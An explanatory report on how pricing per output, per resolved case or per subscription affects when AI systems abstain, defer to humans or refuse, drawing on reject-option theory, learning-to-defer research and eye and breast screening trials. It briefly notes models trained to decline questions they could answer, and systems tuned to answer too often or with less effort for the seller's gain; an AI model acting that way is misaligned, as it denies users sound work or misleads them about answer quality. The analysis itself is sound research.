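# How per-output payment rewards or punishes AI systems that abstain, defer or refuse

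## What does it mean for an AI system to abstain, defer or refuse, and who is paid for what?

Under per-output payment, the buyer of an artificial intelligence (AI) service pays for each unit the system produces, such as a stretch of text, an image, a medical exam or a settled customer query. A subscription costs the same however much the system does. Sometimes a system should give no answer because it is too unsure, a human is better placed to decide, or a rule forbids the request. A company that is paid only for answers has some reason to let the system answer anyway. Whether it does depends on the details of the price and on what a wrong answer costs the company.

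Eye screening for people with diabetes is a simple example. High blood sugar can damage the retina's blood vessels, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and regular screening catches it while doctors can still treat it well. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns either "refer to an eye care professional" or "rescreen in 12 months" (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). Insurers pay the clinic a fixed sum per exam.

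Now suppose the photograph is blurred. The software could guess a grade, ask for a new photograph, or give no result, in which case the clinic could send the patient to a specialist.

Products differ in whether they withhold a grade when an image is poor. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, describes a system that prompts the operator to retake poor images but grades every image, even poor ones. IDx-DR has a separate algorithm that checks focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and it can end with the output "insufficient image quality". In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR in ten primary care offices. About 65% of patients completed the photography at the first attempt. Others needed up to five retries, and nearly a quarter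 needed drops to widen the pupil, which the software recommends when the operator cannot get usable images without them.

In the end, 33 of 852 patients still had no result. Ten of the 33 had retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, a rate at least as high as among everyone else, so sending them home with nothing would have been a poor outcome. The software also made mistakes on the 819 patients who did get a result, missing 25 of the 198 who had the disease and flagging 65 of the 621 who did not.

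### The terms

*Abstention* means that a system gives no answer because it is not confident enough. For example, a chatbot abstains when it replies that it does not know a minor poet's birth year. The "insufficient image quality" output is similar because the software gives no diagnosis when any diagnosis would be unreliable, although it measures the quality of the photograph rather than its confidence in a diagnosis.

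*Deferral* means that the system passes the case to a human or another model, which then decides. A help-desk bot defers when it transfers a billing dispute to an employee. Computer scientists call the problem "learning to defer", and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces it to 2018 work by Madras and colleagues that included the human expert's decisions in the cost function, the quantity that training minimizes. Passing on a hard case is worthwhile only if the recipient will do better with it, so the choice depends on the recipient's accuracy as well as the system's. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds that the expert may have information that the model lacks, for instance because of privacy rules. A doctor, for example, may know the patient's history.

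Abstention and deferral often occur together, but a system can abstain without deferring. When IDx-DR gives no result, someone takes charge of the case if the clinic books a specialist, but nobody does if the clinic does nothing. When the software detects disease and the patient goes to a specialist, the referral follows from the system's answer, so it isn't a deferral, though it is easy to mistake for one.

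*Refusal* means that the system declines a request because of a rule about what it may do, whether or not it could answer. A chatbot refuses when a user asks for a private person's home address.

Many systems can give a *confidence* with each answer, a number that is supposed to be the probability that the answer is right. *Calibration* is how closely that number matches how often the answers are right. If a well-calibrated system gives a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. The *confidence threshold* is the level below which the system hands over instead of answering. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention in language models, describes the usual method as estimating confidence as accurately as possible, then abstaining when it falls below a set value. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers itself. In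 the eye trial, coverage was 819 out of 852, or 96.1%, which the trade calls "imageability".

A hypothetical help desk receives 1,000 queries a day. Its bot answers 600 of them when the confidence threshold is 90%, and 850 when it is 70%. Lowering the threshold therefore adds 250 answers, all with confidence between 70% and 90%. If the bot is well calibrated, between 25 and 75 of the added answers are wrong. If it is overconfident, more are wrong, and the confidence scores alone can't be used to calculate how many.

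### Doubt and policy

Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for all of this, including policy refusals. In their formal scheme, a designer scores each query on whether anyone could answer it, on the model's confidence, and on whether the query and the response fit human values. The system declines if any score is zero. Using one term is reasonable in a survey of methods, since the user gets much the same unhelpful reply in each case.

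For questions about payment, it is better to separate abstaining because of doubt from refusing because of policy. A sharper photograph or a more knowledgeable colleague can resolve doubt, but neither makes a rule-breaking request acceptable, and a human who receives such a request should usually decline it too. A confidence threshold is also irrelevant to such a request, because the model may be entirely able to answer it. The refusal often protects someone outside the transaction, such as the person whose home address was requested.

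The separation is less clean inside the model. For *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. One question in a set might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, which no model can know, and another for a real person's private number. The other two were harmless versions that a model should answer. The researchers ran the questions through three small open models and a retrained version of each, and recorded the activations, which are the numbers a model computes while producing a reply.

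Moving from a harmless question to one that the model declines shifted these activations in a similar direction for both kinds. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the best match in each model was between 0.70 and 0.79. A simple classifier trained to detect policy refusals picked out the knowledge cases 80 to 86% of the time. A classifier trained on the knowledge cases did much worse on policy refusals, at 58 to 63%, where chance is 50%. The two kinds differed mainly in the later stages of the computation. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first settles on declining and then on the reason.

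A company that trains its model to refuse more often on policy grounds may unintentionally change how often it admits ignorance, and vice versa. There is a hint of this in the same study. Models trained first for policy refusals and then for admitting ignorance lost a good deal of general ability, and the opposite order mostly avoided this. The main experiments used models of seven to nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the overlap also appeared in two newer models.

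### The parties, and what a price can act on

Most of these arrangements involve four parties that matter. The seller is the company that provides the system, the buyer pays for it, the person affected lives with the result, and another person receives the cases the system does not answer. In eye screening, these are the software company, the clinic, the patient and the eye specialist. At a shop's help desk, they are the software company, the shop, the customer and the support staff. The person affected usually pays the seller nothing directly and cannot see where the threshold is set.

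In medicine, an insurer pays the clinic for each exam, which complicates the opening case. According to *AI is upending eye exams for patients and providers* (Norman, 2024), the three companies with authorised systems in the United States generally charge clinics subscription or licensing fees, but declined to disclose the amounts. One of them, AEYE Health, tells clinics that they keep 100% of the reimbursement. So the insurer's per-exam payment usually doesn't go to the company that sets the software's threshold.

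The per-exam price may still affect the seller indirectly. A clinic gets less out of its subscription if many exams end without a result, and AEYE Health advertises that its system returns a result for over 99% of patients. A seller can also bear the cost of errors. The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. This liability gives the company a reason to be careful regardless of how it charges.

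The model itself receives no money, under any of these arrangements. A price can change what a system does only by changing what people decide about it, and the seller makes most of those decisions:

- The seller sets the threshold, for example how sharp a photograph must be before the diagnostic algorithm will run.
- It chooses the training. Wen and colleagues describe one method that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trains the model further on the result. They also report findings that such training can make models decline questions they should answer.
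- It writes the product rules, such as when to suggest another photograph or when a bot must transfer a customer to a person. Buyers often have a hand in these.
- It defines what counts as an output. Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, sets out the billing rules for Fin, a customer-service bot from the software company Intercom. Fin's transfer of a customer to a human costs the buyer $0.99 if the buyer configured that transfer as the end of a set procedure, and nothing if the customer simply asked for a person.

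The last of these decisions is easy to overlook. Two sellers can both advertise a price per resolved case but count different events as a resolution, which gives them different reasons to hand cases over.

### The units of payment

Hoffman (2026), in *AI Is changing the price of work*, argues that billing units matter because they set incentives, and gives the example of Rolls-Royce, which in the 1960s began charging airlines for hours of engine operation instead of parts. Rolls-Royce then had to pay for maintenance itself, and reliability improved. The example is encouraging for per-output payment, but it depends on failure being easy to see. Rolls-Royce stops being paid when an engine breaks down, while a chatbot's provider may be paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one.

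These are the main units in use, with the event that triggers payment in each:

- Token. A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word. xAI's *Pricing*, the October 2026 price list for the Grok models, puts grok-4.7 at $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million tokens of output at standard rates. Processing the text triggers payment, and the tokens that the model spends on internal reasoning count too.
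- Image or second of video. xAI charges 4 to 8 cents for an image from its newer image model and 8 to 25 cents for a second of video from grok-imagine-video-1.5, depending mostly on resolution. Generating the file triggers payment.
- Request. A web search that the model runs costs half a cent at xAI, and the call itself triggers payment. The company also charges 5 cents for certain requests that its system blocks for breaking the usage rules before any text is generated.
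- Exam. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, set a national rate of $45.36 for an AI retinopathy exam in 2021, Norman reports, and AEYE Health puts the 2026 average at about $50. The clinic's bill for the exam triggers payment.
- Resolved case. Intercom charges $0.99 when a customer confirms that Fin's answer helped, or leaves without asking for more.
- Seat or subscription. G2's *Fin Pricing Overview* lists Intercom's own help-desk software, with Fin, at $29 per seat per month. Access triggers payment, whatever the system does that month.
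- Share of savings. The US agency that runs Medicare pays private contractors under a trial programme called WISeR to check whether certain treatments meet its coverage rules. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* ties payment to a request that the contractor turns down, or a claim that it denies, for failing those rules.

WISeR differs from the other cases because it pays the contractor for a "no". The contractor's task is to judge requests, and "no" is one of the two answers, so it is not a refusal in the sense defined above. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* confirms that the programme is meant to test AI in this role, with one company in each of six states. CMS requires a licensed clinician to review every request before the contractor turns it down, which amounts to compulsory deferral on the paid answers. CMS also withholds or takes back the payment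 if an appeal overturns the decision.

Sellers also combine units of payment. The investment firm a16z, which has an interest in how AI companies price their products, advises them to charge for outcomes they can measure and attribute to those products. It expects many products to mix per-seat fees, usage credits and outcome fees. A label such as "per-output" can therefore cover contracts with rather different effects.

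### The question

The best threshold, q*, is the one that gives the best result for the people served, counting both errors and the cost of human work. A system with a threshold below q* answers too often and makes mistakes that a handover would have avoided. If the threshold is above q*, the system answers too rarely, and people wait or pay for human help they did not need. The question about any payment rule is whether it gives the seller a reason to move the threshold above or below q*.

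In the invented help desk, a seller that charges a dollar per answer earns $250 a day more with the threshold at 70% than at 90%. It earns the same extra amount whether the queries are about opening hours, where quicker service may justify a few dozen more wrong answers, or about doses of medicine, where even 90% may be too low. The price per answer stays the same even though q* differs between the two cases. A seller that must also refund or compensate for wrong answers has less to gain from a low threshold, and may set it above q* if the compensation is large enough.

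## When should a system hand a case over?

Three amounts determine the best threshold, q*. A correct answer is worth V to the people served. A wrong answer loses them H, through harm, wasted time or the work of correcting it. A handover is worth D, after subtracting the cost of the human who takes the case. None of these amounts includes the price the buyer pays the seller, because it only moves money from one to the other.

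If the system has a probability q of being right, an answer is worth, on average,

qV − (1 − q)H.

The system should answer when this is at least D. Collecting the terms in q gives q(V + H) ≥ D + H, so the condition is

q ≥ q* = (D + H) / (V + H).

Suppose a correct answer is worth $100, a wrong one costs $400 and a handover is worth $60. The break-even confidence q* is then 460/500, or 0.92. At 95% confidence, an answer is worth $95 − $20 = $75 on average, more than the handover. At 85%, it is worth $85 − $60 = $25, so handing over is better by $35, even though the system would usually have been right.

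The threshold q* depends heavily on the cost of a wrong answer, falling to 0.67 if that cost is only $20 and rising to 0.99 if it is $4,000. It also drops from 0.92 to 0.80 if no human is available and the person leaves with nothing, because D is then zero. A clinic with no eye specialist within reach should therefore accept less certain results than a hospital with one on site.

D itself depends on how good the human is. Say the human is right with probability p, makes mistakes that cost the same H, and charges c. Then D = pV − (1 − p)H − c, and substituting this into the formula leaves something simpler:

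q* = p − c / (V + H).

If the human is right 96% of the time and costs $20 per case, D is 96 − 16 − 20 = $60, as before, and q* is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. The system should answer unless the human is more than four percentage points more likely to be right, because a smaller improvement isn't worth $20.

Using one H for all mistakes is often too crude. In screening, missing a disease is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose that, compared with a correct result, a handover loses $40, a false alarm $200 and a missed disease $1,000. The system should then report "healthy" only if the chance of disease is below 4%, since 4% of $1,000 is $40. It should report "disease" only if the chance of a false alarm is below 20%, which means the chance of disease is above 80%. It should hand cases between 4% and 80% to a human.

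### Chow's rule, and what coverage costs

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case, meaning that it gives no answer. A correct answer carries no penalty, an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a penalty of d. The expected penalty for answering is the probability that the system's best guess is wrong, so the system should reject whenever the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − d.

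This is the same rule as the one above, in different units. Compared with a correct answer, an error in the first example loses $500 and a handover loses $40. Dividing both losses by $500 gives 1 for the error and 0.08 for the handover, and 1 − 0.08 is again 0.92.

To apply Chow's rule, a system only needs to know whether a class's probability is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a two-class problem where the penalty for rejection is 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8, whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Confidence scores in that range can therefore be badly off without changing the decision, provided they fall on the correct side of the threshold.

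Errors in the scores do matter near the threshold. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, points out that Chow's rule assumes the scores are the true probabilities and is no longer appropriate when a model has estimated them from data. Suppose a model gives a score of 95% to each case in a group but is right on only 88% of them. If q* is 0.92, it answers all of them when it should have answered none. The survey's preferred remedy is to set the threshold using the model's observed error rates at each setting.

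Hendrickx and colleagues also separate two reasons for doubt. A case may be ambiguous, as when two diseases look alike on a scan, or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Many models' confidence scores reflect only the first kind of doubt, so a model can be wrong about an unfamiliar input while reporting high confidence. A system may therefore need to hand over a case even when its stated confidence is well above q*. A common protection is a separate filter that checks each input before it reaches the main model. IDx-DR's image-quality check, described earlier, works in roughly this way.

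Each step towards fewer errors reduces coverage more than the last. For example, a perfectly calibrated system might face 1,000 cases and be 99% confident on 600 of them, 95% on 200, 90% on 100, 80% on 60 and 60% on 40. As in the first example, a correct answer is worth $100, a wrong one −$400 and a handover $60.

| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers by the system | Extra handovers per error avoided | Total value |
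|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 54 | – | $73,000 |
| 70% | 96% | 38 | 2.5 | $79,400 |
| 85% | 90% | 26 | 5 | $83,000 |
| 92% | 80% | 16 | 10 | $84,000 |
| 97% | 60% | 6 | 20 | $81,000 |

The first 40 handovers remove 16 errors, while the last 200 remove 10. A handover gives up $40 and an avoided error saves $500, so avoiding one error is worth up to 12.5 handovers. The step to 92% stays within that limit, but the step to 97% exceeds it. Chow proved the general version of this pattern of diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), which applies his result to quantum measurement, describes rejection as most effective at first and less rewarding as the target error rate falls.

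Buyers often can't put a cost on a handover, particularly when errors and handovers are measured in different units, such as injuries and staff hours. They can instead set a target, either capping the error rate among answered cases and asking for as much coverage as possible, or setting a minimum coverage and asking for as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both targets lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs, which is to answer when the expected loss on a case is below some cut-off and hand over when it is above.

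When cases get harder, the effect on the threshold depends on how it is set. With fixed costs, the threshold stays the same and coverage falls. A cap on errors usually raises the threshold. A coverage target lowers it, so the system starts answering cases it would previously have handed over. Even when the cases don't change, a buyer in the table who requires 96% coverage gets a threshold of 70% and gives up $4,600 of value.

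### Learning to defer

Chow's d is the same for every case, which is realistic only if the human does equally well on all of them. The 2018 work by Madras and colleagues mentioned earlier, which first appeared as a preprint, was about dropping this assumption. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, describe a system with two stages. A model looks at the case and either makes a prediction or passes. If it passes, a human decides. Training then judges the model by the final decision, whoever made it. For each case the loss is

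(1 − s) × (loss of the model's prediction) + s × (loss of the human's decision),

where s is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it doesn't. Replacing the human's loss with a constant gives the older rejection problem, so Chow's rule covers the special case of a human whose expected loss never varies.

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is weak on the kind that lacks pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting unpigmented melanoma, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Similarly, deferring cases to a human who is biased against some group of people may make the outcome less fair. Madras and colleagues tested their method with three simulated decision-makers, one accurate, one biased and one inconsistent, and found that a model that had learned to defer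 made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both. They used simulations because good records of real human decisions were hard to get, so the strength of the evidence depends on how realistic the simulations are.

Mozannar and Sontag stated the best rule for each input in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. If consulting the expert is free, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on that input. If there is a fee, the system should first express it as a fraction of the cost of an error and subtract that from the expert's chance of being right.

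In the running example the fee is 0.04, since $20 is 4% of $500. Suppose the model is 90% confident. With a fixed threshold of 0.92, it would hand the case over. But if the specialist is right only 91% of the time on cases of this type, deferring is worth 0.91 − 0.04 = 0.87, so the model should answer. On another case the model is 95% confident, but the specialist is right 99.5% of the time about that condition. Deferring is then worth 0.995 − 0.04 = 0.955, so the model should defer even though its confidence is above 0.92. So q* varies from case to case, and a single threshold is a convenient average.

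A developer can't train a model to follow this rule just by minimising its mistakes. A neural network is trained through many small changes to its parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss counts errors, and a tiny change in the parameters normally leaves that count unchanged. Occasionally a decision flips and the count jumps, but neither case gives the training procedure a slope to follow.

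Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that is easier to minimise and, if they choose it well, leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's version treats "defer" as an extra label. On every training example, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the true label. If the expert got that example right, the loss also falls as the model gives more probability to "defer". After enough examples, the score for "defer" reflects how often the expert is right on similar inputs. If the best label has an 85% chance of being correct and the expert a 93% chance, the ideal scores are 0.85/1.93, or 0.44, for the label and 0.93/1.93, or 0.48, for "defer", so the model correctly defers.

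A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it perfectly also minimises the true loss. The standard guarantee is limited because it assumes that the model could represent any function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* that training on the 2020 surrogate may not find a flawless division of labour between model and expert, even when the available family of models contains one. They construct surrogates that do find it, including when there are several experts.

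Training a model with the expert in mind also changes which cases it handles well. Mozannar and Sontag imagine two groups of patients, with an expert who is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it is trained together with the rule for deferring, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn to predict well on the smaller one. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes a related argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that setting a confidence threshold on a finished model is generally suboptimal unless the model is already the best possible predictor.

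The 2020 surrogate also has an adjustable weight that makes the trained model defer more or less often. A seller could use a weight like this to train the model to favor answering over deferring, and a buyer who inspected only the confidence threshold would see nothing unusual.

### Fees that nobody receives

Later work often writes the cost of deferring a case as

α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β.

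Here α is the cost of an error ($500 in the running example) and β is the fee for consulting the expert ($20). Much of the recent research is about how to spend such fees well.

Expert fees add up during training because the usual methods need every expert's opinion on every training example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that consults at most one expert per example. It keeps a set of candidate rules for assigning cases, drops those that perform badly, and is more likely to pay for an expert's opinion when the remaining rules disagree about that expert. In experiments, it matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the expert queries.

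Information can also have a price. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both an expert and something for the expert to consult, such as a retrieved document. A source is worth buying if it reduces the expected loss by more than its fee, and buying it can change which expert is best. Suppose that two experts charge the same, that one errs on 10% of cases and the other on 15%, and that a report would bring the second down to 4%. If the report's fee equals the loss from three errors per hundred cases, the expected loss, including the fee, is 0.07 per case for the second expert with the report and 0.10 for the first without it, so the system should choose the second.

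*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that keeps learning while it works and can correct the answers it buys. For example, a weather model might track daily changes well but always forecast too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth the fee, but they could be once the system has learned to subtract the bias. A system that judges the model by its early, uncorrected errors may stop buying forecasts before it learns to correct them. On four test streams, the paper's method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven alternatives that used the purchased answers unchanged.

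All three papers treat fees as known, non-negative numbers that the system subtracts as it would the cost of electricity. None of the models includes anyone who sets or receives the fee. This is reasonable if a single organisation runs the AI, employs the experts and suffers from the errors, because it then bears every fee and loss in the formula.

Under the arrangements in the previous section, the costs fall on different parties, and the seller may lose a sale each time its system hands over a case. If a buyer paid the seller for each handover, β would be negative for the seller, which these models exclude by assumption. The seller has its own V, H and D, and so its own threshold, while the doctors who receive the deferred cases have their own reasons to welcome or avoid them. The mathematics of deferral still applies to each party separately, but it doesn't establish whether their answers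 agree.

### Tests in breast screening

Breast screening is a good place to test deferral because many programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and biopsies later show who was right. One of the main early tests was of CoDoC, a Google system that decides when to use an existing diagnostic model's verdict. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

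For each past case, CoDoC takes the diagnostic model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome. It never uses the images. From this data it estimates, for every level of the score, whether the model or the clinician does better. It then accepts the model's verdict where the score is very low or very high and defers to the clinician in the middle, much like the 4% and 80% limits above. The developers fitted the rule on 12,169 British cases, only 243 of them cancers. With so few cancers, many thresholds fit equally well, so they smoothed the estimates before choosing.

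They then replayed the records of 25,856 other women. Compared with the usual two readers and a third to settle disagreements, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms while finding as many cancers, and needed 66% less work from clinicians. With different settings, it raised *sensitivity*, the share of cancers found, from 67.6% to 71.0%, but lowered *specificity*, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, from 96.1% to 95.1%. The better choice depends on how one weighs a missed cancer against a false alarm, which is a question about H that can't be answered from the data.

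The same researchers tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that check chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Three improved, with 5 to 15% fewer false alarms. For the other two, no rule for deferring based on confidence scores could have helped significantly. Deferral works only if the scores identify cases that clinicians judge better, and some products' scores evidently don't.

CoDoC's results all come from old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and say that manufacturers still need to learn how clinicians would interact with it. Testing on old records assumes that radiologists would read the deferred cases just as they did when those cases were scattered among thousands of easy ones. They might instead read them better because they concentrate harder, or worse because they tire sooner.

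Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) also used past cases in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. Several of them worked at Vara, a Berlin company that sells screening software. In their design, called decision referral, the AI decides a scan when its confidence is high and sends the rest to a radiologist. It can also flag a likely cancer after the radiologist has read the scan, in case the radiologist missed it.

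*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reported on a milder version of this idea in ordinary German clinics. The study, called PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists. The AI gave no prediction on scans where its confidence was low. Two radiologists remained responsible for every scan, including those the AI had labelled normal, so abstaining did not determine whether a human read the scan.

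According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. With the AI, they also called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. The study was large and took place in a real setting, but it did not assign women to the two groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain. It is also better evidence that AI support helps than that abstention helps, because it has no comparison group in which the AI gave a prediction on every scan.

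The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which the AI scored each scan for risk and didn't abstain. Based on these scores, about 90% of scans went to one radiologist and the riskier remainder went to two. Interim results in the same review show 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard double reading. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists had 44.3% less reading to do in the AI group.

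*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reported the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, again with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference.

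The AI in the Swedish trial only sorted scans, so the trial doesn't show whether AI should hand over more cases or fewer. A sorting system scores every scan, and a person looks at every scan whatever the score. If the system is wrong about a low-risk scan, one radiologist still has a chance to notice. When CoDoC or decision referral is wrong about a case it decides alone, there may be nobody to notice, so the choice of threshold matters more. A sorting system also produces a billable result for every scan, so a price per scan gives its seller no direct reason to avoid sending a woman's scan to two readers, whereas the seller of a system that withholds a result may have nothing to bill for.

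Even a well-chosen threshold may need recalibrating. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in 2026, tested a Google mammography system on 115,973 past scans from the British health service. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared up to 39 months later, while the first human reader found 43.7%. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites on 9,266 cases, without letting its results affect anyone's care. The live scans differed enough from the old ones that the same score no longer indicated the same chance of cancer. The thresholds therefore needed recalibrating, even though the harm from a missed cancer and the cost of a radiologist's time had not changed.

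## How does each payment rule move the point at which a seller's system stops answering?

The best threshold, q*, depends on what answers, errors and handovers are worth to the people served. A seller that wants to earn as much as possible instead sets its threshold by what each of these earns or costs the seller. The small model below, built for this report, shows how far apart the two thresholds can be.

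The seller earns p for each answer and a, the abstention fee, for each case it hands over. In practice a is often zero. If an answer is wrong, the seller keeps p but pays an error penalty, l, so a full refund means l equals p.

If the system has a probability q of being right, an answer earns the seller p − (1 − q)l on average, while a handover earns a. Answering pays at least as well when

q ≥ 1 − (p − a) / l.

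The difference p − a is the extra income from answering. Dividing it by the error penalty l gives the highest risk of error at which answering still pays. For example, if answering brings in an extra $1 and a mistake costs $5, the seller breaks even when one answer in five is wrong, so its confidence threshold is 80%. If there is no error penalty, the seller only compares p with a.

The formula includes neither a correct answer's value to the customer nor the harm from a wrong one. The seller's threshold therefore matches q* only by chance or if somebody sets the payments to make it match.

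The table applies the formula to the 1,000 cases from the previous section, for which q* is 0.92. The price is $1 per answer. The last column is the total value to the people served, not counting what the buyer pays the seller.

| Payment rule | Seller's threshold | Cases answered | Seller's income | Value to people served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention fee, no error penalty | None | 1,000 | $1,000 | $73,000 |
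| Refund only (l = $1) | None | 1,000 | $946 | $73,000 |
| Error penalty of $5 | 0.80 | 960 | $770 | $79,400 |
| Error penalty of $12.50 | 0.92 | 800 | $600 | $84,000 |
| Error penalty of $50 | 0.98 | 600 | $300 | $81,000 |
| Equal pay for answers and handovers (a = $1), with a refund | 1.00 | 0 | $1,000 | $60,000 |

### Refunds and abstention fees

A refund for failure does not by itself make abstention pay, because the seller earns nothing from either a wrong answer or a handover. It therefore loses nothing by answering, even when its confidence is only 6%. In the table, a threshold of 0.92 would be worth an extra $11,000 to the people served, but it would cut the income of a seller that only gives refunds from $946 to $784.

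Refunds still give the seller a reason to build a more accurate system, because it earns another dollar for every error that it turns into a correct answer. But the seller has no reason to let that system decline to answer.

Without an abstention fee, a penalty doesn't change the threshold until it exceeds the price. In this example, a penalty of 12.5 times the price produces the best threshold, and a larger penalty makes the seller too cautious. With a $50 penalty, the seller hands over 200 cases that its system would get right 95% of the time.

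Paying the seller as much for a handover as for an answer has the opposite problem, because both earn a dollar but only the answer carries a risk. Even a one-cent penalty for wrong answers makes the seller hand over every case it isn't certain about. The people served end up $24,000 below the best result, and the buyer pays $1,000 for a system that never answers. A smaller handover fee has a weaker effect. If the seller also refunds wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering equals the fee divided by the price, so a 50-cent fee gives a threshold of 0.50.

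### The cost of producing an answer

So far answers have cost the seller nothing to produce. If each one costs c to run, the condition becomes q ≥ 1 − (p − c − a)/l. Pay on success has the same effect as a refund, since the seller ends up with p only when the answer is right. With no abstention fee, the seller expects qp from answering and spends c, so it answers when

q ≥ c / p.

If each attempt costs 10 cents in computing and a success pays $1, the threshold is 10%. It falls as computing gets cheaper, whatever is at stake for the customer. The threshold would reach 92% only if computing cost 92 cents per attempt, which would leave the seller almost no margin.

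The seller may be even less cautious than this low threshold implies, because a system often has to work out an answer before it can tell how confident it is. By then the seller has already spent c, and under pay on success it loses nothing by delivering the answer. The threshold c/p then determines only whether the system attempts the case.

The seller also chooses how much work its system does before abstaining. Feng and Stiller (2026) studied this in *Who Pays for Thinking?* using 106 programming tasks. The system wrote one or eight candidate solutions, delivered the first that passed some screening tests, and abstained if none did. Customers paid even when the system abstained, either a metered price that covered the discarded text or a fixed price per request.

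When the system handled one task at a time, producing eight candidates instead of one raised the metered bills about eightfold but no more than doubled the running costs. Feng and Stiller calculated which number would be more profitable if the model's owner split the revenue equally with the cloud company that runs it. For two versions of Qwen3.8, producing eight candidates was more profitable under the metered price, while under the fixed price a single candidate was more profitable in every run except one, which was a tie. These results are calculated from measured costs and published prices and do not show what any company did.

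In one run, the extra attempts replaced 27 abstentions with 19 correct answers and 8 wrong ones, so a price can change coverage substantially even when the price is the same for abstentions and answers. If an abstention is worth nothing to users and a correct answer is worth $100, the change leaves them $1,300 worse off when a wrong answer costs them $400, but $1,740 better off when it costs them $20.

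### Subscriptions and fixed budgets

Under a subscription, each answer costs the seller c and brings in no extra income. If the buyer's own staff take the cases that the system hands over, the seller saves c on every handover, and its only reason to have the system answer is the risk of losing the subscriber.

The incentive reverses if the seller must also pay for the human. Without an error penalty, a company that runs a whole help desk for a fixed monthly fee, with answers that cost it 10 cents and staff who cost $20 per case, would let the system answer everything. A penalty of $12.50 per error, which gave the best threshold at a price of $1, would not change that. The penalty would have to be about $249 to give the best threshold here, because each handover costs the company much more.

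Instead of answering well or handing the task over, a system can answer with less effort. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that payment per token can reward wordiness, while subscriptions can reward settling for lower quality. As preliminary evidence, they point to a decline in how well Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, handled complex engineering work. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and changing the default effort level to medium.

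Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as a saving for the provider at the users' expense. That interpretation fits their theory, but the changes were also meant to make the tool respond faster, which many users want, and one case isn't enough to separate the two motives.

Subscriptions charged per employee, or "per seat", give sellers another reason to limit what their systems answer. In a 2025 talk transcribed in *When More Means Less*, from the UC Davis Graduate School of Management, the economist Hemant Bhargava pointed out that a firm that replaces many employees with AI needs fewer seats, so the customers who gain most may pay least. A seller could therefore lose revenue by raising coverage. At $29 a seat, though, the loss from each departing employee is small, and a vendor whose product saved no labour would probably lose the whole contract.

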